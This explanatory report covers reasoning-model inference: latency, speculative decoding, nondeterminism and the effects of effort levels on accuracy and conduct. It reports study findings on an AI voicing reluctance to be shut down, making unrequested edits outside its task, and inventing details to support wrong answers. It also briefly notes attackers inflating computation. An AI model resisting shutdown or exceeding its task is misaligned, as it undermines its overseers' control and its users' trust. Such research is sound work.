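A higher effort level also raises an agent's cost on tasks that don't need it. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that on coding tasks a model solved at every level, the average cost rose with each step up, for all five models tested. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed a bug for 19 cents with reasoning off. At extra-high effort it did the same work, then found the official fix in the project's history, replaced its own fix with that one and ran more tests, for a total of $1.00.

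### The slowest requests

A simple model shows how rare long traces affect an agent. Suppose that thinking length follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve. Let the median be 1,000 tokens and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, be 1. About two thirds of traces then have between 370 and 2,700 tokens. The longest 1 percent exceed

1,000 × exp(2.326 × σ) ≈ 10,200 tokens

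At 80 tokens per second, the median trace takes 12.5 seconds and one of 10,200 tokens takes 128 seconds. A person who asks one question has only a 1 percent chance of waiting that long or longer. But an agent that takes 50 independent steps has about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) that at least one step will take that long.

The agent's total time is easier to predict than the time of any one step. The long traces raise the mean to about 1,650 tokens, so 50 steps take 17 minutes on average, compared with the 10 minutes calculated from the median. The standard deviation is 131 percent of the mean for a single step but only 19 percent for the sum of 50 independent steps, because long and short traces partly cancel out. For the same reason, a company that sends thousands of unrelated requests can forecast its monthly bill.

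In practice, the steps in a request aren't independent, because a difficult task tends to lengthen many of them. The number of steps also varies. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) traces the slowest requests mainly to agents that keep calling the model and its tools without making progress. One remedy it describes is a monitor that ends the work when it detects a stall.

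The lognormal curve may also understate the extremes. In *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, it fitted only 60 percent of the prompts, while a related curve with a heavier tail fitted 93 percent. The lognormal curve's 99th percentile, 10.2 times the median, is still close to the 10.8 measured in that study for chat answers.

### Deadlines and answers cut short

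Some systems can't tolerate even a rare delay. An airbag controller, for example, has to decide within milliseconds of a crash. Engineers of such systems plan for the worst-case execution time, which is the longest a program can take on given hardware for any permitted input. They can estimate it by running the program with many inputs and hardware states and recording the longest time, as *Deep Neural Network Approach to Estimate Early Worst-Case Execution Time* (2021) describes, but they may not know which input is the worst. They can also calculate an upper bound from the code if every loop has a known maximum number of iterations.

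An ordinary forward pass has a known number of operations, so its worst-case running time can be estimated in advance. Early exit and adaptive looping reduce the average computation but not the worst case, since some token may still need every layer or loop. An engineer who must guarantee a deadline therefore has to reserve time for the full depth and can use any time saved only for less urgent work. The time needed to generate a reasoning trace is harder to bound because generation continues until the model produces an end marker, so it has no useful maximum unless the length is capped.

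A token cap sets a maximum length for each reasoning trace. In the lognormal example, a cap of 4,000 tokens limits thinking to 50 seconds and cuts off about 8 percent of traces. A cap of 10,200 tokens cuts off only 1 percent but allows up to 128 seconds of thinking. Both times assume 80 tokens per second, so guaranteeing a maximum wait in seconds also requires a minimum serving speed and a limit on queueing.

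A token limit doesn't guarantee an answer either. In preliminary tests, Moon sent the same problem to Claude Sonnet 5 several times at high effort. Some calls were cheap but returned wrong answers. Others used up the whole token limit without returning an answer, and the provider still charged for them.

Software can instead end the trace and ask for an answer, as in budget forcing. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* They let models with downloadable weights finish their traces on mathematics and programming problems, then cut each trace at points between 10 and 90 percent of its length and had the model continue from there. Accuracy generally rose with later cuts, much as it does with Dean and Boddy's anytime algorithms, although one model sometimes did slightly better when stopped late than when left to finish.

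When the reasoning trace was cut early on a hard problem, models often kept reasoning in the answer, which could become up to ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues tried to prevent this by also inserting the beginning of the final answer. This made responses to mathematics problems shorter but less accurate. It made little difference on programming problems, because the models reasoned in code comments. Limiting only the trace can therefore fail to enforce a deadline, whereas a cap on all tokens still works.

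Wu and colleagues also tried asking the models to hurry partway through. Accuracy hardly changed on easy problems but fell by up to 30 percent on hard ones, mostly because some models stopped reasoning almost at once and returned a wrong answer. When the request came near the end of the trace, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they used tokens to respond to it. Outsiders can't interrupt the reasoning of most commercial models in this way, so these results may not apply to them.

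### Inflated computation and timing leaks

Variable computation also gives outsiders some influence over how much work a system does. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which questions that couldn't be answered as stated led reasoning models to write two to four times as many tokens. People ask such questions by accident, but an attacker could deliberately send inputs that trigger long outputs, to run up an operator's bill or slow the service for others. In the lognormal example, inputs that tripled every trace would raise the average from 1,650 to about 4,900 tokens, and a server with no spare capacity would need three times as many chips to generate them. A cap limits the damage from each request but not the number of requests.

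Response times can also reveal something about a request to an observer who can't read it. If the observer knows the usual serving speed, a long wait before the answer suggests a long trace, and so perhaps a hard question. Uneven serving speeds hide small differences, but probably not a gap of a minute or more. An unusually quick start can suggest that the server had already stored the beginning of the prompt. An operator could hide these differences by holding every answer until a fixed time after the request, but users would lose the faster responses that variable computation makes possible.

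## Can a system run faster without changing its answers?

Shortening a reasoning trace saves time but changes the text that leads to the answer. An operator can also produce each token faster without shortening the trace, by using spare computing capacity, smaller batches or faster chips. These methods don't change the model's parameters, but they can change how the chip rounds its results, and some also change the probabilities from which the server draws tokens.

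### Speculative decoding

In the earlier example of a model with 30 billion parameters, reading the parameters took 12.5 milliseconds per pass, while the arithmetic for one token took a sixteenth of a millisecond. A pass over six tokens would therefore take hardly longer than a pass over one, but the server would have to know the next tokens in advance. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model guesses several tokens, and the large model, called the target, then computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method independently.

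The server checks the drafted tokens from left to right. If the target gives a token probability p and the draft model gives it probability q, the server accepts the token with probability

min(1, p ÷ q)

At the first rejection, the server discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token, giving each possible token a probability proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one more token from the target's probabilities, which it has already computed. Every pass therefore produces at least one token.

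This rule leaves the output distribution unchanged. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, "yes" and "no".

| | "yes" | "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Draft model's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of acceptance once drafted | 1 | 0.6 |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Drawn as a replacement | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The server rejects a draft 20 percent of the time. It then always replaces it with "yes", because only that token is more probable under the target model than under the draft model.

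The same reasoning works for any number of tokens. The probability of drafting and accepting a token is q × min(1, p ÷ q), which equals the smaller of p and q. Replacements add exactly the difference between p and that amount, so the token's total probability is p. A poor draft model makes the system slower without making its answers worse. If the server always takes the most likely token instead of sampling, it accepts a drafted token only when that token is also the target model's most likely one.

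### Why the speed varies with the text

The closer the draft model's probabilities are to the target's, the more tokens survive each round, as *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out. Let a be the average acceptance rate, which is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 in the example, and k the number of tokens drafted per round. If each token's chance of acceptance is independent of the others, then

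average tokens per pass of the target = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

Writing the draft also takes time. If one draft token takes a fraction c of the time for a target pass, the speed-up is the number of tokens per pass divided by 1 + kc. The table uses k = 5 drafted tokens and c = 0.02. Its last column excludes the draft model's arithmetic.

| Acceptance rate | Tokens per pass | Speed-up | Arithmetic per token |
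|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 times | 1.3 times |

The system runs faster even though it does more arithmetic. The extra arithmetic comes from the target model processing tokens that the server later discards. Predictable text takes less time and computation to generate.

Leviathan and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter T5 model with a 77-million-parameter draft model. With ordinary random sampling, the system accepted 62 percent of drafted tokens in translation and 53 percent in summaries, and ran 2.6 and 2.3 times as fast. A draft model ten times larger raised the acceptance rate in translation to 71 percent, but it was so slow that the system ran only 1.4 times as fast. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues made the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla run 1.92 times as fast on news summaries and 2.46 times as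 fast on code. They suggest the speed-up was larger on code because code contains many common sequences that a small model can predict.

Drafting more tokens per round can raise the average speed slightly, but in the Chinchilla tests it always made the time to finish a text more variable. An operator who cares about the slowest requests may therefore prefer short drafts.

The method also depends on spare arithmetic capacity, which a busy server lacks. The chip in the earlier example can serve 200 requests at once before arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters. If every request sends six tokens through each pass, that limit falls to about 33 requests. Beyond it, processing tokens that are later discarded takes time the server could have spent on other users.

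### Faster rules that are no longer exact

*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026) describes a widely used, looser version of the rule, in which the server draws each replacement directly from the target's probabilities. In the "yes" and "no" example, the probability of "yes" would then be 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64 instead of 0.70.

*Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) loosens the acceptance test on purpose. The exact rule is equivalent to drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and accepting the token if p ÷ q is at least that large. The looser rule first subtracts a tolerance from the random number, and the size of the tolerance depends on how uncertain the target is. With a tolerance of 0.1, the server in the example would accept 70 percent of drafted "no" tokens instead of 60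 percent, and the probability of "yes" would be 0.65.

Both changes make the output more like what the smaller model would produce. The finished answer may differ only slightly, but the proof no longer applies, so the operator has to measure the difference. A customer who knows only that a service uses speculative decoding can't tell which rule it uses.

### Drafting the answer while the model is still thinking

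The August 2026 method of Valluri and colleagues needs no second model. Partway through the reasoning trace, the server copies the request, ends the trace in the copy and has the same model start writing an answer, much as budget forcing does. The model also continues reasoning on the original request. When the full trace is ready, the server checks the early answer with the exact acceptance rule, using the probabilities after the partial trace as q and those after the full trace as p. It keeps the part of the early answer before the first rejection, and the model writes the rest.

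Two programs for the same task may differ in a variable name near the top and agree for many lines afterward. To use those later lines, the server searches the draft for the words the model has just written and proposes what follows them. This step, called suffix decoding, has no probabilities q, so the server accepts a proposed token only if it is the target's top choice. Valluri and colleagues call the step approximate because always taking the top choice changes the distribution when sampling is on.

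The tests used two models of about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. When the models wrote whole classes of code, the method reduced latency by 18.5 percent for Qwen and 24.1 percent for Gemma. When they wrote single functions, it reduced latency by 2.9 percent for Qwen and 14.6 percent for Gemma. The method speeds up only the answer, not the reasoning trace, which took about 21 of the 25 seconds when Qwen wrote single functions.

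Most of the gain came from the approximate step. With Gemma on whole classes, the exact check alone reduced latency by 7.9 percent. Suffix decoding alone reduced it by 24.1 percent, and adding the exact check made no further difference. An operator who requires an unchanged distribution would therefore get about a third of the improvement on this task. The tests ran one request at a time on each chip, so the extra drafting had little competition for computing power. Drafting slowed Qwen's reasoning by about 5 percent while it was under way, and hardly slowed Gemma's.

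### Fast modes and faster chips

Customers usually buy speed as a setting and don't choose the method behind it. For its fast mode, Anthropic promises faster output and unchanged capabilities, but not a shorter wait for the first token. It describes the method only as "a faster inference configuration". Anthropic offers the mode for Claude Opus 5.5, at $40 per million output tokens, and for Claude Fable 5.2. When a customer exceeds the limit on fast requests, the server returns an error, and the developer's software can retry at standard speed. Each response includes the speed the server used.

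OpenAI sells a similar setting, which was called priority processing until July 30, 2026, according to its developer documentation. *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises speeds up to 2.5 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also promises a more consistent speed than the standard service, even at peak demand, so customers pay partly for a more predictable wait.

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a tier in August that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. An 8,200-token answer would take 11 seconds at 750 tokens per second and 102 seconds at 80. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* now lists the tier for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

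The extra speed comes from hardware made by Cerebras. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), written for Cerebras, explains that each chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and holds 44 gigabytes of memory. The parameters stay on the chips, which removes the slow transfers from outside memory that limit ordinary chips. A large model spans several wafers, and tokens pass from one to the next as they move through the layers.

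Er says that the higher speed doesn't reduce quality, and reports two tests. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, in 11 hours, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and reached comparable accuracy. This compares two models, so it can't show whether Ultrafast changes GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. The second is more relevant because it ran the same model at the same effort level on both services. Ultrafast finished GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, 5.6 times as fast with no loss of quality.

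Cerebras ran both tests itself, on hardware it sells. An independent check would have to send the same large set of questions to both services at the same effort level. If a model gets 80 percent of 2,500 questions right on each service, random variation alone leaves a margin of error of about 2 percentage points on the difference between the scores. Such a test could rule out a large loss of quality, but equal scores would not mean the two services give the same answers.

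### Why other people's requests can change an answer

Even with sampling off, the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt. This happens because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

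A layer adds up thousands of products for every number it computes. The chip has many cores, or processing units, that work side by side. With a large batch, each core can compute complete sums for different requests. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and add the partial results at the end. The batch size therefore affects the order of the additions and, because of rounding, the result.

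Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, argues that a language model's answers vary because requests are processed in different batches. It rejects the common explanation that the cores finish in a random order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. The programs in an ordinary forward pass fix the order of additions for a given batch, and one multiplication of large tables gave identical results 1,000 times in a row. But when He computed the first row of such a multiplication by itself and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results differed. The server is repeatable if it receives exactly the same set of requests, but a single user can't control the other requests in the batch, so to that user the answers vary unpredictably.

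These differences are usually far too small to change the output. But when two tokens are nearly tied for first place, a tiny difference can reverse their order and change which one is chosen. The two answers can then diverge from that token on.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B with sampling off, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The server produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

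Both versions are true, so this split did no harm. In a calculation, a different token could lead to a different result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, argue that benchmark scores are hard to reproduce for this reason. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the NeurIPS version of the same study, finds that responses can change significantly with batch size, the number of chips and the chip version. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy.

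Speculative decoding also changes how many tokens the target model processes at once, which can change the order of additions. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues therefore claim only that the distribution is unchanged "within hardware numerics", and they don't expect identical text even with sampling off. A fast mode that uses smaller batches or more chips could alter individual answers in the same way without changing average quality.

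### Making the server repeatable, and what it costs

The remedy is to add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. It rewrote the kernels for the three operations in a forward pass that add up many numbers: matrix multiplication, attention and a step that rescales each token's state. The new kernels are batch-invariant, meaning that a request gets exactly the same numbers whatever else is in the batch.

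Attention was the hardest because it adds over all the earlier tokens, and when the text is long, the server has to split that work among cores. Standard software chooses the number of pieces according to how busy the chip is. For 1,000 earlier tokens, it might use four pieces of 250 at one moment and two of 500 at another. The new kernel instead fixes the piece size at 256 tokens, so it always splits those 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

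With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test on one chip, the serving program vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens with the smaller model Qwen3-8B. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60 percent longer than the original. The laboratory had not put much work into optimizing the kernels, so the slowdown could probably be reduced.

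Repeatable arithmetic is also useful in reinforcement learning, where one program generates the answers and another uses them to update the model. In the laboratory's experiment, rounding differences between the two programs made the model's reward collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the two programs produced identical numbers, and also when the laboratory left the differences in place but corrected for them in the training formula.

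Serving software soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a repeatable mode, based on the laboratory's kernels, for SGLang, another widely used serving program. Operators have to choose repeatability. vLLM doesn't guarantee it by default, even with the same model, prompt and settings, according to an answer in its user forum under the heading *Two different runs give different answers*. The user who asked had measured accuracies of 82 and 24 percent in two runs with sampling off. A gap that large probably has some cause besides rounding.

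Batch-invariant kernels make a server's answers repeatable only as long as its hardware and software stay the same. A new chip or a new version of a software library can change the order of additions. A company that wants to reproduce an old answer exactly, for example to investigate an accident, would need to keep the old hardware and software as well as the prompt.

### Rounding and the decision to stop computing

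Rounding could presumably also change how much computation a token gets, though this is an inference from how the networks work, not an experimental result. CALM and Ouro both stop processing a token when a score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and rounding makes the score 0.8001 in one batch and 0.7999 in another, the token stops in the first batch but goes through another layer or loop in the second.

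Even if rounding rarely flips a single decision, it may not be rare for a long answer to contain at least one flip. If one decision in 10,000 falls close enough to the threshold for rounding to flip it, an answer of 1,000 tokens with 2.5 decisions per token would have about a 22 percent chance of at least one flip. Many flips would not change the text, because a token near the threshold has often already reached its final value, but they would still slightly change the state used to compute later tokens.

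A scheduler that replaces finished tokens after every loop may add to the problem, because it changes which tokens share a batch. One user's rounding could then depend on when other users' tokens stop. Batch-invariant kernels should prevent this by making each token's score independent of the rest of the batch. Even with these kernels, a server wouldn't be repeatable if it lowered the loop count under load, as Du and colleagues' controller does.

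## Does longer thinking make answers and conduct better?

Raising the effort level, unlike buying speed, is meant to improve a model's answers, and on hard tasks it usually does. On FrontierCode, which asks agents to write changes to real software projects, the Claude Fable 5 family scored 11.5 percent at low effort and 30.9 percent at max, according to Digital Applied (2026). GPT-5.5, however, stayed near 5 or 6 percent regardless of how much it thought.

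The gain usually shrinks as effort rises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the model's scores on CursorBench, a set of coding tasks drawn from real use of the Cursor editor. The model scored 68.0 percent at medium effort and 73.4 percent at max, so the three levels above medium added 5.4 points in total.

A simple model shows why accuracy flattens and how it can also fall. Suppose that each further 1,000 tokens of thinking corrects 20 percent of a model's wrong answers but overturns 3 percent of its right ones. On a hard task that starts at 40 percent, accuracy rises to 51, 59 and then 66 percent, in smaller and smaller steps. On an easy task that starts at 100 percent, it falls to 97, 95 and then 93 percent. Both tasks approach the same level:

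share of wrong answers corrected ÷ (share corrected + share of right answers overturned) = 0.20 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 87 percent

How often longer thinking corrects a wrong answer or overturns a right one varies by task. More thinking can lower a model's score only if the model sometimes overturns right answers. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites traces in which a model had the correct answer, then abandoned it for a longer, incorrect path. Training matters too. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some training methods produce models that can sustain long traces, while others produce models that do better with short ones however hard the problem is.

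### Requested length and natural length

Researchers compare short and long thinking in two ways. In a controlled comparison, they ask the model to think longer, for example by setting a larger thinking budget, and check whether accuracy changes. In a natural comparison, they run the same question several times without asking for any particular length, then compare the shorter runs with the longer ones.

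An operator can learn what a higher effort level will do only from the controlled comparison. In a natural comparison, a long trace may be the result of a mistake rather than its cause. Suppose a model makes a wrong deduction early in a logic puzzle, runs into a contradiction and uses 5,000 tokens looking for the error without finding it. Its final answer is wrong, but stopping it earlier wouldn't have produced a right one. Natural comparisons are still useful for choosing among several answers to the same question, since those with shorter traces may be more reliable.

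The two methods can give opposite results for the same model and task. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns more generally that accuracy figures are hard to compare across studies that don't specify how the model used its computation.

### Tasks on which longer thinking hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used both comparisons on tasks chosen to expose harm from longer thinking. They tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. For the controlled comparison, they gave most models a phrase such as "think harder" and a maximum token budget, and ran OpenAI's models at low, medium and high effort. Larger budgets led to longer reasoning, though the correlation was modest. For the natural comparison, they collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

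The first task was to count two things, so the answer was always 2. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits you have. In between, Gema and colleagues inserted one to five distractors, which were either statements full of irrelevant numbers or snippets of Python code.

With the numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right when it thought little or not at all, but only 85 to 90 percent when it thought at length. With the code, its accuracy fell to about 80 percent. On questions with five numerical distractors, DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were right 70 percent of the time and its longest only 30 percent. That drop appeared only in the natural comparison, so it doesn't show that a larger budget would have made R1 worse. In the traces, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors, apparently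 trying to use everything in the prompt.

A variant of the task used questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and R1 again did worse with larger budgets. OpenAI's o3 did better when the question contained more distractors, presumably because the distractors hid the resemblance to the famous puzzle and o3 no longer applied its solution.

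In the second task, which used real data, the models predicted 500 students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the true grades. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. When the prompt included the data and grades of 8 or 16 other students, all the models predicted better, and for eight of the nine the error no longer changed much with the length of the trace. With these examples, a model could base its predictions on similar students' grades instead of on assumptions about what affects grades.

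The third task was a set of 200 logic puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. The table shows how accuracy changed with longer thinking for three of the models. "Mixed" means the change was within the margin of error, reversed direction as thinking got longer, or differed between versions of the task.

| Task | Comparison | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
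| Counting, numerical distractors | Controlled | Fell | Steady | Steady |
| | Natural | Fell | Fell slightly | Fell sharply |
| Counting, code distractors | Controlled | Fell | Rose | Steady |
| | Natural | Fell | Mixed | Steady |
| Grades, no examples | Controlled | Fell | Mixed | Fell |
| | Natural | Mixed | Steady | Mixed |
| Logic puzzles | Controlled | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| | Natural | Fell | Fell | Fell |

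On the puzzles, longer runs were less accurate for all three models, but asking for more thinking had no consistent effect, so the two comparisons must stay separate. In the shortest traces, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tried every possibility and kept doubting earlier deductions. Gema and colleagues suggest that an explicit budget may keep a model from doing this. The runs may also have grown long because they had already gone wrong.

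These models are more than a year old, and no one appears to have published the same tests on 2026 models. Later models may have learned to ignore the distractors. The 2026 evidence that more thinking can lower a score comes from other kinds of tasks.

### Questions of fact

Thinking helps a model work something out, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions from three collections, without access to a search engine. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", which let them count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

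More thinking rarely led to more correct answers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort, with no further improvement at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. According to Zhao and colleagues, the smaller budget had often stopped them before they finished reasoning.

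The number of wrong answers changed much more than the number of correct ones. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got wrong rose by 25 percentage points from the lowest to the highest effort level. About 95 percent of its new errors were on questions it had previously abstained on. The share of wrong answers rose by 9 points for GPT-5 and 12 points for o3-mini. It fell for two of the 14 models, Grok-3 mini and a small model trained on R1's output, mostly because these models abstained more often. Longer thinking therefore mainly changed how often the models answered, and the direction depended on the model. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would not show most of this change.

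In one trace, gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to fairly sure of 2005 after inventing details that supported the date. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes. They also report that on SimpleQA, the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46 percent of the way through a trace at low effort but 17 percent of the way through at high effort. The wrong answer could still have come after more tokens at high effort, because those traces can be much longer. If the high-effort trace is eight times as long, 17 percent of it is about three times as many tokens as 46 percent of the short one.

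Zhao and colleagues support their results with an argument from information theory. After training, a model's only information about a fact is what its parameters and the prompt contain. Further computation can rearrange this information but not add to it. If a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday, its guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, whether it thinks for ten tokens or ten thousand. This limits what thinking can achieve, but thinking may still help a model recall or combine facts that it did learn. The argument doesn't apply when the model can search the web, because searching brings in new information.

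However, longer thinking doesn't always help when a task involves searching. *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) cites a test by the company FutureSearch on more than 150 real web research tasks. For three of the four leading models, higher effort cost much more and produced equal or worse scores. FutureSearch attributes this to the difficulty of finding the information, which more thinking doesn't make easier.

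### Trap tasks and ordinary work

One could object that these failures come from tasks built to produce them. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, including one that adds irrelevant sentences to school math problems, and they acknowledge that most of their tasks are artificial.

A rough calculation supports the objection for average accuracy. Suppose that 2 percent of requests contain a trap of this kind, and that longer thinking lowers accuracy on them by 12 points but raises it on the rest by 5. The traps then lower overall accuracy by 0.24 points, while the other requests raise it by 4.9. Someone choosing a single effort level for all requests could safely ignore the traps. But distractors are not evenly spread. They may appear all the time in a system that puts loosely related documents into every prompt, and an outsider who can add text to the prompt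 could insert them on purpose.

Many ordinary tasks are also too easy for the effort setting to matter. Saxton ran one model at low, medium and high effort, three times each, on a piece of code with eight planted bugs and on a set of ten short math and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks. High effort took roughly 50 percent longer than low effort on the code and roughly a third longer on the problems. Saxton points out that two small tasks can't show whether effort matters on long, hard work.

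The strongest evidence against the objection comes from coding tasks taken from real software projects. On a later version of FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort, with 63.6 percent on the larger set of tasks, and did worse at each of the three levels above. According to Anthropic, the share of correctness checks it passed kept rising with effort, but at high effort and above it more often made small changes nobody had asked for, such as adding a comment to a neighboring file or editing a documentation page. FrontierCode counts any change outside the task as a failure, even a helpful one, because it tests whether a project could accept the work without further edits.

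A calculation with made-up numbers shows how such a score can fall while the code improves. Suppose higher effort raises the share of correct solutions from 80 to 85 percent, but raises the share with an unrequested change from 2 to 12 percent. If correctness and unrequested changes are independent, the share of solutions that are both correct and within the task falls from 78 to 75 percent. A user who welcomes extra documentation would prefer the higher setting, but one who has to review every changed file might not.

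The older Claude Fable 5 kept more of its changes within the task at the same effort levels, and its score kept rising up to the highest level. More thinking therefore doesn't inevitably cause the decline. Asking Claude Fable 5.1 to be brief and leave out unnecessary comments also reduced the extra edits. Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending machine business, is another test besides FrontierCode on which a model did best below the highest effort level. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, in a correction made two days after publication, gives that model's best effort level on the test as high instead of max.

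### Refusals and harmful requests

Unrequested edits are a matter of conduct as well as quality, and effort may affect other kinds of conduct too. A model with more time to think might notice harmful requests more often, and might also get better at recognizing harmless requests that only sound dangerous. A test has to measure both, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless.

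Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests to four open-weight models of up to about 20 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 32 times with thinking and 32 times without. For 70 to 97 percent of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request, thinking did not change whether the model refused more than half the time. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

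The decision seems to come early. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of the trace, before it had written any reasoning. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer, the classifier ranked them correctly 84 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model. This alone could mean that most requests were clear-cut. Ri and colleagues therefore also cut traces off after 20 percent of their length and generated eight answers from each. They measured the disagreement among these answers as

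4 × q × (1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. The measure is 1 if the answers split evenly and 0 if they all agree. It averaged less than 0.2, about the level at which 95 percent of answers go the same way. The remaining 80 percent of the trace rarely changed the outcome. Many traces did contain sentences that leaned first towards refusing and then towards complying, or the reverse. But about 74 percent of these apparent changes of mind came when the outcome was already all but settled.

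*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, also from 2026, found a larger effect of reasoning effort. Its tests spread the harmful purpose across the prompt, so the model had to piece it together. Without additional text in the prompt, GPT-oss-120b responded safely 72 percent of the time at low effort and 91 percent at medium, but only 92 percent at high. The gains were larger when the purpose took more reasoning to reconstruct.

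The two results are compatible. Thinking can help a model recognize harm that has to be inferred, but it adds little when a request is openly harmful, because the model can recognize that while reading the prompt. Part of the improvement could also come from general caution, since the smaller model of the same family also refused more harmless requests when it thought. Gema and colleagues cite earlier work by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) in which more computation made models more resistant to attacks, though the models sometimes got stuck in unproductive reasoning.

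### Self-preservation and honesty

Gema and colleagues also tested whether longer thinking changes models' answers about themselves. They used 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about attitudes that could matter for safety. A typical question in one set is whether the model is okay with its developers unplugging it now that they have built a better assistant. Without extended thinking, 60 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's answers accepted being turned off, compared with 47 percent with the most thinking. For o3 the figure rose slightly, from 72 to 76 percent, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71 percent.

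Without thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to say flatly that it had no feelings about being turned off. With a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, it wrote about a reluctance to stop being able to help people, and often questioned whether this preference was real or simulated. This shows that a model's stated attitude can depend on how long it thinks, but a questionnaire answer is weak evidence of what a model would do to avoid being turned off. Gema and colleagues also singled out this set of questions because its trends were clear. Most of the other sets showed weak or inconsistent trends, and with so many combinations of model and question set, a few clear trends could appear by chance.

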